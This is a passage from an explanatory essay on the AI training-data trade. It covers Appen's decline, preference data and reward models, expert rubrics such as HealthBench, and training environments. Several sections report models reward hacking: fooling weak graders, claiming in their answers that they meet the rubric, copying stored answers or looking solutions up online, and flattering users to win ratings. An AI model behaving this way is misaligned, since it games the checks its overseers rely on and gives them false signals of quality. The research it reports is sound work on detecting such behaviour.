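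Appen's sales fell by 13% in 2022 and by 24% in the first half of 2023. CNBC reports that Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Google and Amazon had provided 80% of its revenue. Analysts said Appen's largest customer had cut its spending by 34%, which Appen would neither confirm nor deny. By September 2023 Appen's market value was about $150 million, roughly 97% below its peak.

Some of the damage was Appen's own fault. A former manager told CNBC that workers had used automated tools on data that clients believed people were labelling by hand. He also said that the division for smaller clients had shrunk from more than 250 clients to fewer than 100 in 18 months. These accounts come from former staff, and Appen replied that it had won 89 new clients in half a year. But if the manager's numbers are roughly right, Appen was losing the customers who could have made it less dependent on the big five. The Motley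 Fool's *Is the Appen share price an AI bargain-buy yet?* (2023) reports that an analyst on an earnings call that year asked whether "maybe the crowd model is dead".

In January 2024 Google ended all its contracts with Appen, which said it had received no warning. CNBC later reported that Google had provided $82.8 million of Appen's $273 million in revenue for 2023, or 30%. Appen's shares fell 41% to 27 cents, according to Business News Australia, and its chief executive left two weeks after the announcement.

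When Appen lost Google's work, it could stop paying the people who did it, but it still needed its managers, engineers and offices. If the work earned Appen's average gross margin for 2023, about 36%, it had contributed around $30 million a year towards those costs. Appen now had to cut them or cover them with income from other customers.

Appen's other customers did spend more. Its revenue fell 14% in 2024, to $234.3 million, but excluding Google it rose 16%. Much of the growth came from China. In the first half of 2026, sales in the division that covers China, Japan and Korea rose 80% from a year earlier, to $76.2 million, largely because of generative AI projects, and made up 64% of Appen's revenue. Sales in the rest of the world fell 27%, to $43.7 million.

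Appen is now smaller and steadier, with $44.7 million in cash and no debt. Its revenue is running at about $240 million a year, a little over half the 2021 record. The only share price available for 2026 is A$1.20, from the investor site Simply Wall St. That is more than four times the price after Google left, but still 97% below the peak.

Appen also still depends on a few customers. The top five provided 67.9% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 71.4% a year earlier. The company acknowledges this as a material risk on its *Annual General Meeting* page for 2026, but adds that each of these customers has several separate projects with it. Having separate projects is not very reassuring, since Google ended all of its projects at once.

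### Which objections held

The objection about customers held up best. Appen lost almost a third of its revenue when Google left, and Scale missed its targets in a year when AI developers were spending heavily. Thiel's answer, that a supplier can sell to everybody, works poorly when a few companies buy most of the data.

The doubters were also right that labelling is a service. Appen's margins have stayed in the range that Casado and Bornstein gave for service companies, and Scale's were at best slightly above it. Automation helped Scale, but after eight years its margins were still below those of a software business.

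The objection that labelling is a commodity was half right. Simple labels did become cheap and interchangeable, but customers cared enough about quality to leave Appen and to pay more for specialists. The prediction that algorithms would remove the need for labels has been wrong so far. Appen's sales collapsed in 2023 while Scale's were growing fast, which suggests that Appen's troubles had more to do with its particular customers and the quality of its work than with a disappearing market.

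Investors who were right about the business did not always gain by staying out. Avoiding Appen in August 2020 spared investors a 97% loss, but those who turned down Scale in 2019 for much the same reasons missed a nearly fourteenfold rise in its valuation over five years.

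## How language models changed what developers buy

Post-training created demand for new kinds of labelled data. Developers first bought written example answers, then preference comparisons, then rubrics and finally training environments.

### Written example answers

To produce an example answer, an annotator takes a question or instruction, called a prompt, and writes what a good assistant would reply. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its Llama 2 chatbot, includes a prompt that asks for a poem to help someone remember the first ten elements of the periodic table. The annotator wrote ten lines, from hydrogen to neon. The supplier delivers a file of prompts paired with answers, and the developer trains the model to predict each answer word by word, much as in pre-training. The training program corrects the model's mistakes in predicting the answer but not the prompt.

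An early large project of this kind produced InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI hired about 40 annotators through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, after testing whether they could recognise harmful answers. The training set of example answers covered about 13,000 prompts. At first the annotators had to write the prompts too, because few of OpenAI's customers sent plain instructions to its older model, GPT-3.

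Meta found that a fairly small number of good answers was enough. Its results improved when it set aside millions of examples from other sources and used several thousand better ones that its suppliers' annotators had written. It stopped collecting answers after 27,540. Meta also noticed that data from different suppliers could produce models of markedly different quality, so a developer couldn't choose a supplier on price alone.

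Besides passing on the annotator's mistakes, an example shows the model one good answer without showing which others would be nearly as good and which would be terrible. The examples may also be no better than what the model can already write. Meta's researchers compared 180 of the annotators' answers with the model's and were surprised to find that the model's were often just as good. The comparison was small and informal, but it convinced Meta to spend more of its annotators' time on preference comparisons, since people can often recognise a better answer than they could write.

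### Preference comparisons and reward models

For Llama 2, an annotator wrote a prompt, received responses from two versions of the model and chose the better response. The annotator also marked how much better it was, from "significantly" to "negligibly". Each resulting record contains the prompt, both responses and the annotator's choice. OpenAI had instead asked its annotators to rank four to nine responses at a time, which is efficient because ranking nine responses produces 36 pairwise comparisons.

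The developer uses the file to train the second model in RLHF, called a reward model. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, *r*, for how good the answer is. Annotators never supply such numbers. The program works them out from the choices, using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If answer A has a reward of 3 and answer B has a reward of 2, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, which is how often the reward model predicts annotators would choose A. A gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 103 and 102 would also give 73%.

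The reward model starts as a copy of the language model, with the part that outputs words replaced by one that outputs a single number. For each comparison, the training program calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. If the reward model scores A one point above B, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The program then adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty.

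Once the reward model works, it can score the chatbot's answers without an annotator reading each one. OpenAI used it on another 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The training program also subtracted points when the chatbot's writing drifted too far from how it wrote before this stage, to stop it from exploiting the reward model's errors.

| | InstructGPT (2022) | Llama 2 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
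| Example answers | About 13,000 prompts | 27,540 answers |
| Preference data | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | 1,418,091 comparisons |

The difference in preference data is smaller than it looks, because rankings of four to nine answers for each of 33,000 prompts contain about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairwise comparisons.

The results made a strong case for buying such data. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Annotators who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. Data from about 40 people had therefore improved the answers more than making the model over 100 times larger had, at least for the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers made.

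Preference comparisons also gave suppliers repeat business. Meta collected them in weekly batches because a reward model trained on a chatbot's earlier answers becomes less accurate as the chatbot improves. Meta's reward models were still getting better when it stopped collecting data.

### Where preference comparisons fall short

People often disagree about which of two answers is better. OpenAI's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of the annotators they had learned from with 72% accuracy, and those of other annotators with 70%. Meta's reward model for helpfulness was 81% accurate when annotators rated one answer significantly better, but 55% accurate when they saw almost no difference.

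A comparison also doesn't record why the annotator chose an answer. If annotators often choose longer answers because those answers are more thorough, the reward model may learn that length itself is good. Dzieza and Field give the example of chatbots that learn to tell users they have made an excellent point, which is much easier than learning to check facts against reliable sources.

Annotators also have to understand the answers. Most people can compare two poems, but few know enough medicine to tell which of two treatment plans is safer. Developers therefore began to hire doctors and lawyers to compare answers. Dzieza and Field report that this often produced models that sounded more expert but were still too unreliable to be useful. A doctor who prefers an answer because it mentions a dangerous drug interaction can't convey that reason just by choosing it.

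### Rubrics and HealthBench

The doctor can write the reason down in a rubric. According to Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, the idea comes from teaching, where a rubric lists what markers should look for in an essay. The criteria in rubrics for AI are often short statements that are either true or false of an answer, and they can carry negative points.

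The best-known public example is HealthBench, the OpenAI test with the question about an unresponsive neighbour. In *Dissecting HealthBench*, Liu and Liu (2025) report that 262 doctors from 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, about ten per conversation. Most of the conversations are synthetic, and 85% are in English, so they may miss some of the ways real patients describe their problems. OpenAI made HealthBench to test models, but rubrics for training work the same way.

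A program scores an answer by adding up the points for every criterion the answer meets, including negative points, and dividing by the total positive points available. Negative totals count as zero. Suppose a rubric has positive criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points and a penalty of 4 points for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that meets the first two criteria but recommends the unsafe dose scores (5 + 3 − 4) / 10 = 0.4.

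Penalties let doctors make some mistakes count heavily against a chatbot. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who work for a company that sells a medical chatbot, describe an example in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. A user asks about a patient with haemophilia whose bleeding won't stop. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user right away to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It subtracts 10 for not directing the user to emergency help. The company's chatbot mentioned fluids but did not tell the user to call for help or give a dose. It scored −3 out of 25, which counts as zero, even though its advice about fluids was right.

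To train on a rubric, the developer has the model write several answers to the same prompt. A second AI model, the grader, checks each answer against each criterion, and the training program makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

Good rubrics are hard to write, so projects often have several specialists check them. For *PRBench* (2025), a collection of rubrics for law and finance, a second expert reviewed each finished rubric and agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. *LexRubric* (2026) had three legal experts work in turn on each of its 649 questions and paid each expert $44 to $74 per question, so a reference answer and a rubric with about 19 criteria cost $132 to $221 in pay. That is much less than the $800 a specialist would earn for ten hours at $80 an hour, so costs vary widely with the difficulty of the task and local wages.

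### Why code and mathematics came first

Developers don't need rubrics for many problems in mathematics and programming, because software can compare a model's numerical answer with the correct one or run its code against a set of tests. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that such a check is equivalent to a rubric with one criterion. With automatic checking, a model can make thousands of attempts without anyone reading them. OpenAI trained its o1 model this way, and the success of o1 made developers want similar training for other kinds of work.

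Legal work has no such test. Whether a clause protects a client depends on what the client wants, which court hears the dispute and what the other side does, and the answer may take years to emerge. Two good lawyers might write quite different clauses. A consultant's advice to close a factory is just as hard to check, since the company can't both close the factory and keep it open to compare the results.

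Badly designed code can still pass every test, and some professional tasks have a single right answer. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a collection of tasks in investment banking, law and consulting, needs fewer criteria for the banking tasks because the answer to many of them is one number, such as a company's updated earnings. Suppliers told Dzieza and Field that demand is highest for fields where the work is both valuable and fairly easy to check. Software engineering comes first, followed by finance and consulting. Law is also popular, though legal work is harder to check.

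### How models exploit rubrics

Rubrics seem to work better than simpler ways of scoring open-ended answers. Gunjal and colleagues used several methods to train a small model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, and tested each version on another 1,000. Training on experts' example answers gave a score of 20.4%. Having an AI grader rate each answer from 1 to 10 gave 23.9%, and letting the grader see a reference answer raised this to 31.7%. Using the doctors' rubrics gave 34.8%.

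From these figures, the rubrics appear to have added only about three percentage points to what the grader could do with a good reference answer. The test also used HealthBench's own rubrics, which favours models trained on similar ones, and the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells rubrics. Still, the large gap between imitating experts and being scored against their criteria helps explain why developers buy so many rubrics.

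The grader is a weak point. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared HealthBench's grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with doctors who had judged the same answers. The grader's agreement score was 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement on both met and unmet criteria. Random errors would matter little over thousands of answers, but a model in training tries many kinds of answer, and training reinforces whichever ones earn points, including those that fool the grader.

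Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, measured this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model on medical rubrics, once with a weak grader and once with a stronger one, and had three leading models check the graders' decisions. At regular intervals they looked at the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. With the weak grader, all three checkers rejected 39% of these apparent gains early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was to give full credit when a criterion required two things and the answer contained only one.

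Training with the weak grader first raised the model's HealthBench score, then erased a quarter of that gain, even though the grader was still giving the model high scores at the end. A developer that saved money on the grader could therefore waste much of what it had paid doctors for the rubrics.

A better grader doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. AI judges preferred the model trained with the stronger grader when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and less concise. Most of the improvement came on criteria that gave points for mentioning something, and a model can satisfy more of those by writing more. None of the criteria in this experiment carried negative points, which may have made the problem worse. Doctors might have disagreed with the AI judges.

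Models can also learn to praise their own work. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model whose answers increasingly included statements that they satisfied the rubric, even when they left out the explanation the prompt asked for. Late in training, all eight of the model's attempts received full marks on 41% of the prompts, so the scores on those prompts could no longer separate good attempts from bad ones. A developer then needs stricter grading, a better rubric or harder prompts, and may have to pay specialists again for the last two.

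### Training environments

Developers can use a rubric to grade a report about a company's sales, but they also want models that can open the spreadsheet and do the calculations, so they buy training environments. Barber and Denain give the example of a copy of Excel in which a model has to make a pivot table (a kind of summary table) showing revenue by region.

Software engineers build the copy of the program and decide what the model can do in it, such as clicking, typing or running code. Someone who knows the work then creates the sales data, writes the instruction, makes a correct version of the table and helps write the checker. The checker is a program that compares the model's table with the correct one. The supplier usually delivers the environment as a self-contained software package, so the developer can run many copies at once. Each task comes with its own starting files and checker.

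During training, the model attempts the same task many times, and the training program makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing because there is nothing to compare. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so another annotator should try to solve it without seeing the answer. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer may replace the task with a harder one. Tasks therefore stop being useful as models improve, even though the copy of the program remains usable.

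A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, but one interviewee estimated that a good copy of a complex product, such as the messaging program Slack, costs around $300,000. A single copy can support hundreds of tasks. If a developer buys the expensive copy and 300 tasks at $1,000 each, it pays $600,000, or $2,000 per task. With the simple copy, the total would be $320,000. These sums are consistent with the contracts that interviewees described, which were often worth between hundreds of thousands of dollars and several million per quarter.

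The tasks are also getting longer. *DAYJOB* (2026) contains tasks in healthcare and finance, including one to check whether anything should stop a new client's fund from sending out its first reports. A professional would need about 14 hours for the average healthcare task and 17 for the average finance task, compared with 7 in GDPval, an earlier collection from OpenAI. The average finance task has 26 files and 66 criteria. Whoever creates such a task has to assemble plausible client records and know exactly what is wrong with them.

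Smaller tasks also take a lot of work. The *FinEvo-Bench* (2026) team spent about 1,200 hours preparing 120 finance tasks, an average of ten hours each. At $80 an hour, each task would cost $800, within the $200 to $2,000 that developers usually pay.

### Weak checkers

Suppose the checker for the pivot table only checks that the right revenue figure is next to each region's name. The model could calculate the figures some other way and type them in without making a pivot table. If the supplier has left the correct table in a folder the model can open, the model could just copy it. In either case the checker would give full marks, and the training program would make the model more likely to cheat again. This is called reward hacking, and NIST, the US government's standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent it.

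Models also exploit loopholes in practice. Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that looked up a solution online or found the repaired code in a later version of the project they were supposed to fix. The interviewees consistently named resistance to such tricks as the most important quality of an environment. One founder said that achieving it takes "many many iterations". Each time, somebody has to read what the model did, find the loophole and close it without making the checker so strict that it rejects correct work, as the tests in SWE-bench Verified did.

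A researcher at one AI developer complained that many suppliers had AI quickly generate buggy websites, which made the training environments useless. A model that practises on a buggy copy of a website may learn to work around faults that the real one doesn't have.

### What developers spend on environments

No reliable figure exists for developers' total spending on environments in 2026. The best-known number comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. There is no confirmation that Anthropic did so.

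The investor Wing VC gave a much lower estimate. Its *RL Environments for Agentic AI* put Anthropic's yearly spending at tens of millions of dollars, mainly on environments for coding and computer use, and expected it to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Yearly spending of $50 million, for example, would rise to between $150 million and $250 million. Wing VC called Anthropic the largest single buyer but found OpenAI's spending harder to isolate.

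Other recent figures don't separate environments from the rest of the trade. In July 2026, 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* relayed a SemiAnalysis estimate that leading developers would spend more than $10 billion on data that year. The article also describes environment data as a market of that size, but the estimate covers all data spending. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites Forbes as reporting that the six largest Chinese developers pay American suppliers about $500 million a year for all kinds of data.

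Estimating suppliers' revenue gives a rough check. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that specialise in environments. If 35 of them had two customers each, and each customer paid $1 million a quarter, together they would take in $280 million a year. Surge, Mercor and other large suppliers also sell environments, and may well earn more from them than the specialists do. A total of $500 million to $2 billion for 2026 seems plausible, which would be 5% to 20% of what developers spend on labelled data.

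Most of this money probably pays for tasks rather than copies of software. Even 500 simple website copies would cost only $10 million, the same as 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each.

### Higher prices, but continued demand for older products

The table below shows roughly how the cost of one item has changed, assuming that a written answer takes half an hour and a comparison takes five minutes. Both are priced at $30 an hour, the rate Surge paid for such work, according to Dzieza and Field. The rubric is assumed to take a specialist ten hours at $80 an hour. The first three rows show only annotators' pay, while the last shows what developers pay suppliers.

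| Product | Who makes it | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| Written example answer | A good writer | $15 |
| Preference comparison | A careful reader | $2.50 |
| Rubric | A specialist | $800 |
| Environment task | A specialist, often with an engineer | Usually $200–2,000 |

Prices did not rise at every step, because choosing an answer is quicker than writing one. Comparisons cost more when the annotator has to be a doctor, but the big increase came with rubrics. The hardest tasks now cost far more than the table shows. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered $20,000 for a complex software task possible but rare, while the price given for high-quality software tasks in the July 2026 SemiAnalysis discussion was above $10,000. In China, 硅星人Pro reports a price of around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for one record of every step of a work task.

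The change favoured suppliers that could recruit specialists, and some of them expanded into environments. Mercor did so in July 2026 by buying Deeptune, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026). But developers kept buying the older products. Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, told Dzieza and Field that demand for old and new products alike keeps growing and that they are almost complementary. Chen has an interest in saying so because he sells all of them, but developers' buying habits support his claim. Barber and Denain heard that demand for example answers was growing for tasks in which a model has to alternate between reasoning and using software tools, where it can be easier to produce one good example than a working checker. Developers behind the leaders also tend to prefer examples, because large-scale reinforcement learning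 is hard to set up.

The newer products often include the older ones. For each task in *APEX-Agents*, experts wrote a rubric and an ideal answer, then graded the answer against the rubric to make sure the two matched. Developers also save a model's successful attempts in an environment and use them as example answers for later training.

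## Whether human data limits the progress of large models

People who call human data a bottleneck for AI may mean that developers are running out of public text for pre-training, that specialists who can make post-training data are scarce, or that human data now costs more than computing. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a developer could run out of web pages and still find plenty of tax lawyers to make post-training data, or find lawyers scarce and still spend far more on computing than on human data.

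### How much public text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2022; updated 2024) is the best-known forecast of when public text will run out. It measures text in tokens, pieces that average about 0.8 of an English word. It estimates that Google's index covers 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page. At about 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the paper gives a middle estimate of 510 trillion and a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

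Much of this text is junk, and Epoch AI thinks developers can use 10% to 40% of it without making their models much worse. But a model can learn from the same text several times, which has the same effect as having three to five times as much text. If a developer keeps 20% of the 510 trillion tokens and reuse multiplies that by four, the effective stock is about 410 trillion. Epoch AI estimates it at around 300 trillion, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

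The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion tokens in just under four years, hence the forecast of 2028. The researchers combined this trend with a second projection based on the growth of computing, and gave an 80% chance that developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. Even a large error in the estimated stock would not change the date much. With 2.4-fold growth, ten times as much text would last only another 2.6 years.

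The date when the stock of text runs out depends more on how developers train their models. A small model trained on extra text is cheaper to run than a large one of similar ability, so developers often use more text than would give the best model for the computing used in training. The stock would run out in 2027 with five times the usual amount of text per parameter, and would have run out in 2025 with 100 times the usual amount.

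In the 2022 version of the forecast, Epoch AI predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It revised the forecast after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than collections of books and papers, and that reusing text did little harm.

By November 2026, developers had largely used up the good public text, according to 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026). The article gives no measurements, and OpenAI and Google did not publish the sizes of the training sets for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so the claim is hard to check directly. But a shortage of text has not stopped progress. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all its gains came from post-training. Anthropic, xAI and Google still benefited from more pre-training during this period.

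Villalobos and colleagues expected roughly this. They thought developers would probably get around the shortage with AI-generated text, other kinds of data and more efficient training, although people often cite their paper as a warning that progress will stop.

Some researchers did not think developers could solve a shortage of training text by paying people to write. If 10 million people typed 40 words a minute for eight hours every day, they would produce 70 trillion words in a year. Even at $10 an hour, those 29 billion hours of work would cost $290 billion, about 30 times what developers spend on labelled data, so suppliers can't replace the web as a source of text.

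### Text that only some developers can use

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who helps build open models, argues in *We aren't running out of training data* (Interconnects) that the real shortage is of open data, which anyone may use and share. The largest developers can license archives or use their own models to generate more text, but smaller ones may be unable to afford either.

Lambert gives the example of Reddit, whose licence costs about $60 million a year, as much as a cluster of several thousand advanced AI chips. Google can easily pay that, but companies such as Cohere and Mistral would struggle to. The licence also covers only a small part of the data a model needs. Reddit posts made up 3.4% of Dolma, the open text collection that Lambert's team used. He suspects that large developers sign such deals mainly to avoid lawsuits.

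His argument is compatible with Epoch AI's forecast, which counts all public text, whether or not developers may use it. The open supply could shrink well before 2028 if more websites put their text behind licences or ask developers not to copy it. Lambert adds that data made by people is the most expensive kind, and the hardest for open developers to buy and share. A shortage of data could therefore help the leading developers by holding back their poorer competitors.

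### How scarce specialists are

If suppliers earn $10 billion a year and pay two-thirds of it to annotators at an average of $80 an hour, they buy 83 million hours of work, the equivalent of about 42,000 full-time workers. The world has millions of doctors, lawyers, accountants and engineers, so developers are far from running out of professionals.

They can still run short of people with a particular speciality who are free in a given month and can write a good rubric. High pay in some fields suggests that this happens. In 2025 the supplier Labelbox paid about 20% of its contractors more than $90 an hour and expected rates for top experts to reach $150 to $250 within eighteen months, according to the news site ForkLog. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026. Advertisements tend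 to feature the best-paid work, but that rate is five times the $80 used in the calculation above.

Some suppliers now secure specialists in advance. 虎嗅网 reports that Handshake employs about 800 experts full time, although most of the industry uses contractors. This makes sense only if Handshake expects steady demand or thinks it would struggle to find the same people again.

Knowledge that nobody has written down is harder to buy. An accountant can explain how to file a tax return, but only a few employees may know why one company closes its accounts in an unusual order. Records of people using software can capture some of this knowledge, although they often don't show why users did what they did. 硅星人Pro describes the founder of a profitable AI app who asked a friend at DeepSeek about technical trends. The friend advised him to sell his users' data instead, and he was tempted when he saw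 the prices.

### Zhu and Kang's comparison with computing

The claim that data costs more than computing comes largely from *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by the computer scientists Zhu and Kang. They added up the estimated 2024 revenue of major suppliers, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. The total was 3.1 times the combined computing cost of the final training runs for leading models released that year, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 2.

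The paper's text gives revenue for only one supplier, Scale, at $870 million. Adding Surge's $1.2 billion brings the total to $2.07 billion, not counting Mercor and Labelbox. Dividing that total by 3.1 gives about $670 million for computing, or roughly $110 million for each of the six models.

This total depends heavily on which models are on the list. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024 but released it the next year. Epoch AI estimates that the training used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those figures give a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Adding about $390 million, a middle value, to the computing total would cut the ratio from 3.1 to about 2.

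Supplier revenue is also a poor measure of what the data for these six models cost. Scale's revenue included work for the US Defense Department and other customers that were not training chatbots. Suppliers also sold data for models that came out later or never came out, and Scale's and Mercor's revenues could both include payment for the same work. On the other hand, the total leaves out smaller suppliers and annotators whom developers employed directly, which makes it too low. These errors may partly cancel out, but the total still covers a year of data for the whole industry, not just for these models.

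The larger problem is that Zhu and Kang count only marginal computing costs, meaning the cost of the final run that produced each released model. They leave out failed runs and the experiments developers used to decide how to do the final run, but the suppliers' revenue includes money from data that developers bought for experiments or threw away.

To find out what limits progress, it makes more sense to compare all spending on data with all spending on computing for research and training than to look only at marginal computing. Marginal computing is the right measure of what it would cost to train the same model again, but the second run would require no new labelling because the developer would already have the data. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, more than twice the combined revenue of Scale and Surge from all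 their customers.

Zhu and Kang also calculate that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. The first figure can't be the growth in total spending. If $2.07 billion were the result of 88-fold growth, all the suppliers together would have earned $24 million in 2023, but Scale alone earned about $290 million in 2022. The figure may be an average of the companies' growth rates, since Zhu and Kang say it mostly reflects Mercor, which grew from almost nothing.

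They add two examples of single models:

| Model | Training examples | Assumed labelling cost | Computing cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | 140,000 | $14 million | $500,000 | 28 |
| SkyRL-SQL | 600 | $60,000 | $360 | 167 |

The arithmetic is correct, but both labelling costs assume a price of $100 per example, and MiniMax did not publish what it paid. Labelling would cost as much as computing at $3.57 per example for MiniMax-M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL. Zhu and Kang point out that their conclusion would hold even at $10 per example. But the $100 price is for a person to label each example, and developers can get many examples much more cheaply by having another model produce them.

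MiniMax's accounts also show how little of a developer's computing goes into one final training run. Epoch AI found that the company spent $142 million on computing for research and development in the first nine months of 2025, 284 times the $500,000 for MiniMax-M1. Even if MiniMax had paid the full $14 million for data, that would be only a tenth of what it spent on computing for research and development in those nine months.

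### What developers spend on each

OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and training environments in 2025, according to ForkLog. It expected to spend more than $9 billion on training that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. Leaked accounts reported by TechSpot make the training figure plausible. They show that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, including $10.59 billion that went to Microsoft, which rents computing power to it.

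Other developers' accounts don't list spending on data separately, but they give an upper limit for it. Epoch AI divided three companies' costs into computing, staff and everything else. Purchased data should be in the last group, along with rent, marketing and other bills. Anthropic's staff costs can't be separated from its other non-computing costs, so its upper limit includes all staff pay.

| Developer and period | Data | Computing for research and training | Data ÷ computing |
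|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $1 billion | Over $9 billion | About 0.1 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Less than $2.9 billion | $4.1 billion | Less than 0.7 |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Less than $86 million | $142 million | Less than 0.6 |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | Less than $48 million | $183 million | Less than 0.3 |

The true ratios for the last three are probably far below these limits. All four companies spent more on computing than on data, and the one with reported data spending spent about nine times more.

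Computing budgets have since grown much larger. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That includes the cost of running its models for customers, but it is about as much as all developers together spend on labelled data in a year. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026, according to The Decoder. That is about three times the size of the whole labelling industry.

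### The price of writing all the text

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, estimates what it would cost to hire people to write from scratch the entire training set of each of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Its result sounds like Zhu and Kang's but answers a different question.

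If a person writes 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries, a trillion words cost $2.1 billion. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or 12 trillion words, which would cost around $26 billion at that rate.

For every model studied, writing the training text would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model. It would have cost 300 times as much for GPT-4 and 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3, partly because DeepSeek-V3 was cheap to train. At three of the ten developers whose revenues were examined, the text would have cost more than the company's annual revenue.

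They consider these figures very low. Their method prices the Encyclopaedia Britannica at $85,560, although its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce. But the method also counts the cost of replacing every word in a training set, whereas a developer that had to pay for all its text would order much less and choose it more carefully.

The cost is hypothetical, because developers copied most of this text without paying for it. Kandpal and Raffel use it to argue that writers deserve compensation, which is why their title contains the word "should". Critics reply that a model learns from public text much as a person does, and that a programmer who learns from a blog post doesn't owe its writer a share of a later pay rise. The figures mostly cover text for pre-training, so they don't describe the labelling trade.

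### Forecasts of spending on data

Will DePue, who has worked at OpenAI, expects developers to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. In *A Stargate for Data*, he puts current spending with outside suppliers at roughly $7 billion. Spending would have to almost double every year to grow from $7 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2030. He also calls more than tenfold growth quite reasonable, but tenfold growth would bring spending to only $70 billion.

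His forecast covers more than labelled data, since he expects developers to license private archives and even buy whole companies for their records. It depends on the assumptions that free text will run out and that nobody will soon find a way to train models on far less data. Two further assumptions are that the last pieces of data will be worth the most, because a system that does all of a job is much more valuable than one that does 99% of it, and that developers will spend comparable amounts on data and computing, because both are essential.

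The last assumption is the weakest, because a company can need two inputs and still spend far more on one than the other. In 2025, OpenAI spent about a ninth as much on data as on training. At that ratio, spending $100 billion a year on data would imply spending $900 billion a year on training.

OpenAI's own plans are more modest. ForkLog reports that the company expected to spend $8 billion on experts and environments in 2030. The Decoder reports a later forecast that puts OpenAI's training costs at nearly $440 billion through 2030. If that total starts in 2026, subtracting planned spending for 2026 and 2027 leaves an average of about $114 billion a year for 2028 to 2030. The $8 billion would be 7% of that average, so OpenAI's spending on data would shrink slightly relative to training costs even as it grew eightfold.

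Such plans can change quickly. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes an older OpenAI forecast, apparently from 2024, in which the annual cost of training data fell from $500 million to $200 million towards the end of the decade. The later figure for 2030 is 40 times higher, although the two forecasts may not cover the same kinds of data.

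DePue also thinks data suppliers are a good investment. He calls them an "AGI long, ASI short", meaning they should do well while developers are building AI that can do most human jobs, and badly once AI is so far beyond people that developers no longer need human data. By then, he argues, most other businesses would be in trouble too. But a supplier can fail much sooner for ordinary reasons, such as losing its customers, as Appen did.

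### What "bottleneck" means

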